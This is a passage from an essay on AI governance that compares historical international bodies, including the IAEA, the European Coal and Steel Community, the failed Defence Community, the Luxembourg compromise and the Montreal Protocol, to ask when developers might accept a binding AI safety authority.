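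Governments also limit what inspectors see. The protocol allows "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant behind panels, and the agency eventually agreed to a procedure that left much of the design out of view. The American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude anything with direct national security significance. Iran applied the protocol for two periods without ratifying it, then stopped in 2021. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, it suspended all cooperation with the agency.

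Managed access could also protect AI developers' trade secrets. Inspectors could test whether a model helps with biological weapons without seeing the code that trained it. They would have more trouble checking whether the developer was training another model elsewhere, a problem similar to the one inspectors faced in Iraq.

The agency's 35-member board can find a government in breach by majority vote, so the accused government cannot veto the finding. But the board can do little more than withdraw the agency's help and recommend that the conference of all members suspend the offender's privileges, which takes a two-thirds majority. Serious penalties have to come from the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Altman's proposed forum, which he modelled on the IAEA, would be much stronger than that agency if it could cut members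 off from AI models without outside approval.

### Coal and steel under a High Authority

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed a common authority over French and German coal and steel. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in 1951. The High Authority of the new European Coal and Steel Community had nine members, who could not take instructions from governments and decided by majority. It could give companies binding orders and fine them, and companies could appeal to a new court. These powers over companies make it a closer precedent for a joint AI safety body than most international bodies, which can bind only states.

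Each government had its own reason to accept. West Germany escaped Allied controls on its heavy industry and negotiated as an equal five years after its defeat. France gained access to German coal and a say over the industry that had armed Germany. Belgium got temporary subsidies for its expensive mines, partly from a levy on German and Dutch coal. Italy could keep its steel tariffs during a five-year transition. The Netherlands feared an unaccountable High Authority, so its negotiators pressed for a council of national ministers that would have to approve some of the High Authority's strongest measures.

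Britain never bargained over such details. France wanted governments to accept the principle of a binding authority before the talks began. The Dutch agreed, but reserved the right to change their minds if the principle proved unworkable. Britain wanted to take part without any prior commitment. France set a deadline of a day or so, and the British cabinet declined on 2 June 1950.

The demand for advance acceptance was the immediate obstacle, but Britain also had less to gain. It mined about half of Western Europe's coal and sold much of its steel outside Europe. Its government had nationalised the coal mines in 1947 and was preparing to take over the steel companies. Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, reportedly said that the Durham miners would not accept it. British ministers might therefore have refused the finished treaty even without the demand for advance acceptance.

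Under Hassabis's plan, developers would make a similar advance commitment, because they would join a voluntary review without knowing when its tests would become compulsory. A reservation like the Dutch one might persuade a hesitant company to help draft the charter. The other companies would lose little by allowing it, since any company could refuse the finished charter anyway.

The High Authority found its powers harder to use than the treaty suggested. Steel companies had to charge the prices they published, but by 1954 many were charging something else. The High Authority tried to allow average deviations of up to 2.5 per cent from the published prices, but the court struck this down after France and Italy sued. In 1959, as unsold coal piled up, the High Authority asked the council of ministers to let it declare a crisis and impose production quotas, and the ministers refused. They approved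 compulsory quotas for steel under the same article of the treaty in 1980, when the industry was in such trouble that all the governments wanted them.

### The vote against a European army

The same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952. It would have merged most of their forces into one army with a common budget, under a nine-member commissariat. France proposed it mainly to let West Germany contribute soldiers without having a national army. The most important decisions would have needed unanimity among ministers, so the treaty was more cautious about majority rule than the one that created the Coal and Steel Community.

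Four countries ratified the treaty. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly defeated the treaty by voting 319 to 264 to end its debate without considering the text. Communists opposed an alliance against the Soviet Union, Gaullists opposed the loss of the French army, and many other deputies opposed German rearmament in any form. Britain wasn't joining, so France would have faced Germany without it. Stalin's death and the end of the Korean War had also made a Soviet attack seem less likely than in 1950.

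Pierre Mendès France, the prime minister, had tried to save the treaty earlier that month by asking for changes, including a veto for each member during the first eight years. The other five members refused. Nobody knows whether the veto would have won over enough deputies, since it would not have addressed the concerns of those who objected to German rearmament itself.

France soon accepted German soldiers under a different arrangement. In 1955 West Germany joined NATO with its own army, and a revised intergovernmental alliance, the Western European Union, limited West German weapons. Britain joined that alliance and promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of the members, except in an overseas emergency. Britain had refused to let a High Authority control its coal mines, but it accepted a majority decision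 about its troops when the question was narrow and it had an escape clause.

### The empty chair and the Luxembourg compromise

The European Economic Community began in 1958 with the same six members. Its treaty phased in majority voting, which was due to cover more subjects from January 1966. In 1965 the Community's executive, the Commission, proposed linking farm subsidies, which France wanted, to an independent income for the Community and more power for its parliament. President Charles de Gaulle wanted only the subsidies. When the talks missed their deadline at the end of June, he withdrew French ministers from the Council for about seven months.

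The other five neither gave in nor expelled France. De Gaulle could hardly leave altogether, because French farmers benefited from the common market and many of them had voted against him in the presidential election that December. In January 1966 the six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg. They agreed that they would try to find a solution all could accept when a majority decision affected a member's "very important interests". France added that discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text recorded the disagreement.

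The treaty's voting rules did not change, but members behaved for years as though they had. Ministers avoided votes even on minor matters, partly because each government might later want the same protection. The informal veto weakened in 1982, when other members outvoted Britain on farm prices despite its objection. From 1987 a new treaty, the Single European Act, extended majority voting so that members could complete the common market. By then most governments, including Britain's, expected to lose more from other members' vetoes than from being outvoted themselves.

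France resisted majority voting in the European Economic Community without leaving it. A large AI developer could do the same by withdrawing its experts from a standards board until the other members promised not to outvote it. The board's members-only benefits would keep the developer from resigning, as the Community's did with France, but would not make it accept majority decisions. The tactic would be harder if the charter let the board decide without the absent member.

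### Ozone controls that a majority can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its first targets were modest. By the end of the century, industrial countries had to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. But an unusual clause let members make those targets stricter for everyone.

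Under the clause, an "adjustment" tightens the controls on a chemical that the protocol already covers. Members first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a qualified majority can decide. The adjustment then binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. An "amendment", which adds a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. When a government joined, it therefore knew which chemicals a majority could later restrict further.

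Under the original rule, two thirds of the countries voting had to agree, and they had to account for at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Since a reform in 1990, the two thirds have instead had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. If an AI body with five leading developers and ten smaller ones adopted a similar rule, the ten smaller companies would have two thirds of the votes but would still need three of the five leaders. The leaders would need at least six of the smaller companies.

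In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996. They made both changes by consensus and have apparently never used the majority vote that the treaty allows. The voting clause may still have helped, because a government that expected to lose a vote had a reason to compromise. But its record doesn't show how a country would behave after losing one.

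Every member state of the United Nations has nevertheless joined. Four features explain most of this:

- Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol unless those countries follow its rules. A country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers.
- A fund pays the extra costs of developing countries. In 1990 negotiators set aside $160 million for its first three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined, which both did by 1992.
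- Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received a grace period of ten years.
- Substitutes were available or close to it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

DuPont had another reason to support a treaty, because American producers expected strict national rules and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. AI developers that face state laws in California and New York might support a wider binding body for the same reason.

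The main weakness of the comparison is that CFCs had substitutes. Downs and colleagues argue that most of the early cuts required little sacrifice. A company that gave up CFCs could sell another coolant, often at a higher price, whereas a developer that delays its best model may have nothing equivalent to sell. The later phase-out went much further than the first targets, but by then the substitutes had become cheaper.

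The Montreal Protocol has no corps of inspectors, but anyone with the right instruments can measure banned gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China closed illegal factories. A secret AI training run doesn't leave a trace that rivals can measure from another continent, so an AI body would need access to data centres or to records of chip sales.

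### What made binding power acceptable

| Body | What it could decide | What members gained | Protection for powerful or reluctant members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's authority | Ownership of dangerous atomic plants | Eventual American disarmament | None for the Soviet Union | Refused |
| IAEA under the 1970 treaty | Inspection of civilian nuclear work | Technology and assurance about neighbours | Exemption for five countries; veto on UN penalties | Nearly universal |
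| Coal and Steel Community | Orders and fines in two industries | Coal, markets, German equality | Ministers' approval for the strongest measures | Six joined, Britain declined |
| Defence Community | Command and budget of a joint army | German soldiers without a German army | Unanimity on the main questions | France rejected it |
| Economic Community | Trade and farm rules | A common market and farm subsidies | Informal veto after 1966 | France returned |
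| Montreal Protocol | Tighter limits on listed chemicals | Trade, money and time | Two majorities; new chemicals need ratification | Universal |

Narrow scope helped only when governments could accept being outvoted on the subject. Baruch's authority would have covered a single technology, but one that could have decided a war. The Coal and Steel Community covered two large industries, yet a bad decision would have threatened its members' money and jobs rather than their survival. AI developers could probably also accept being outvoted on tests of whether models help with biological weapons. Control over training runs is also a narrow power, but a company that expects the next model to decide the AI race would be about as unwilling to give it up as Stalin was to give up building the bomb.

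In every case where governments accepted binding power, members received benefits that non-members did not. Such benefits were not enough by themselves, however. The Defence Community offered France German soldiers under common command, but France chose NATO, which provided a similar benefit without a supranational army. A joint AI body would face the same competition if companies could get insurance or government contracts through a weaker arrangement, such as the White House accord, which lets them choose their own auditors.

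The strongest members kept some protection wherever binding power lasted, partly because a text without such protection seldom gets through negotiation. As a result, the rules can be weakest for the members that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from its compulsory inspections, which would be like exempting Google and OpenAI from a testing regime. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a better solution because it protects the large users as a group without letting any one of them block a decision.

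### Whether weak bodies grow strong

The IAEA, the ozone agreements and world trade rules all support the idea that a body can start weak and become stronger. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a convention that required little more than research and cooperation. Under the postwar trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they reversed the rule, so that a ruling would stand unless every member, including the winner, rejected it.

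The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but still has no system of inspection. In 1992 Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it on a large scale, and negotiations on a verification protocol began three years later. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. A comparable scandal had helped the IAEA gain powers in the 1990s, but the Soviet violations did not lead to inspections under the convention.

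The difference may have arisen because the IAEA already had experienced staff, access to plants in dozens of countries and a material that inspectors could weigh. Inspectors in biology would have had fewer of these advantages and more to inspect, because organisms can be grown from tiny samples in ordinary laboratories. AI resembles biology in that a model's weights are easy to copy, but it resembles nuclear energy in that training a frontier model still takes large data centres and specialised chips.

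International bodies can also lose binding power. The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits were binding, but Canada withdrew from it, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target. The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's appeal judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A losing country can now stall a ruling by appealing it, which restores much of the old veto over rulings.

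Even the successful bodies gained authority only with their members' consent. The IAEA needed a new treaty and then a new protocol, and each government had to consent to both. Members of the ozone agreement accepted at the outset that a majority could tighten certain rules, before anyone knew who would lose from it. The founders of an AI body could write a similar clause into its charter. A qualified majority could then tighten an existing test for biological risks, but a test for a new danger or a power to halt training would need each developer's signature.
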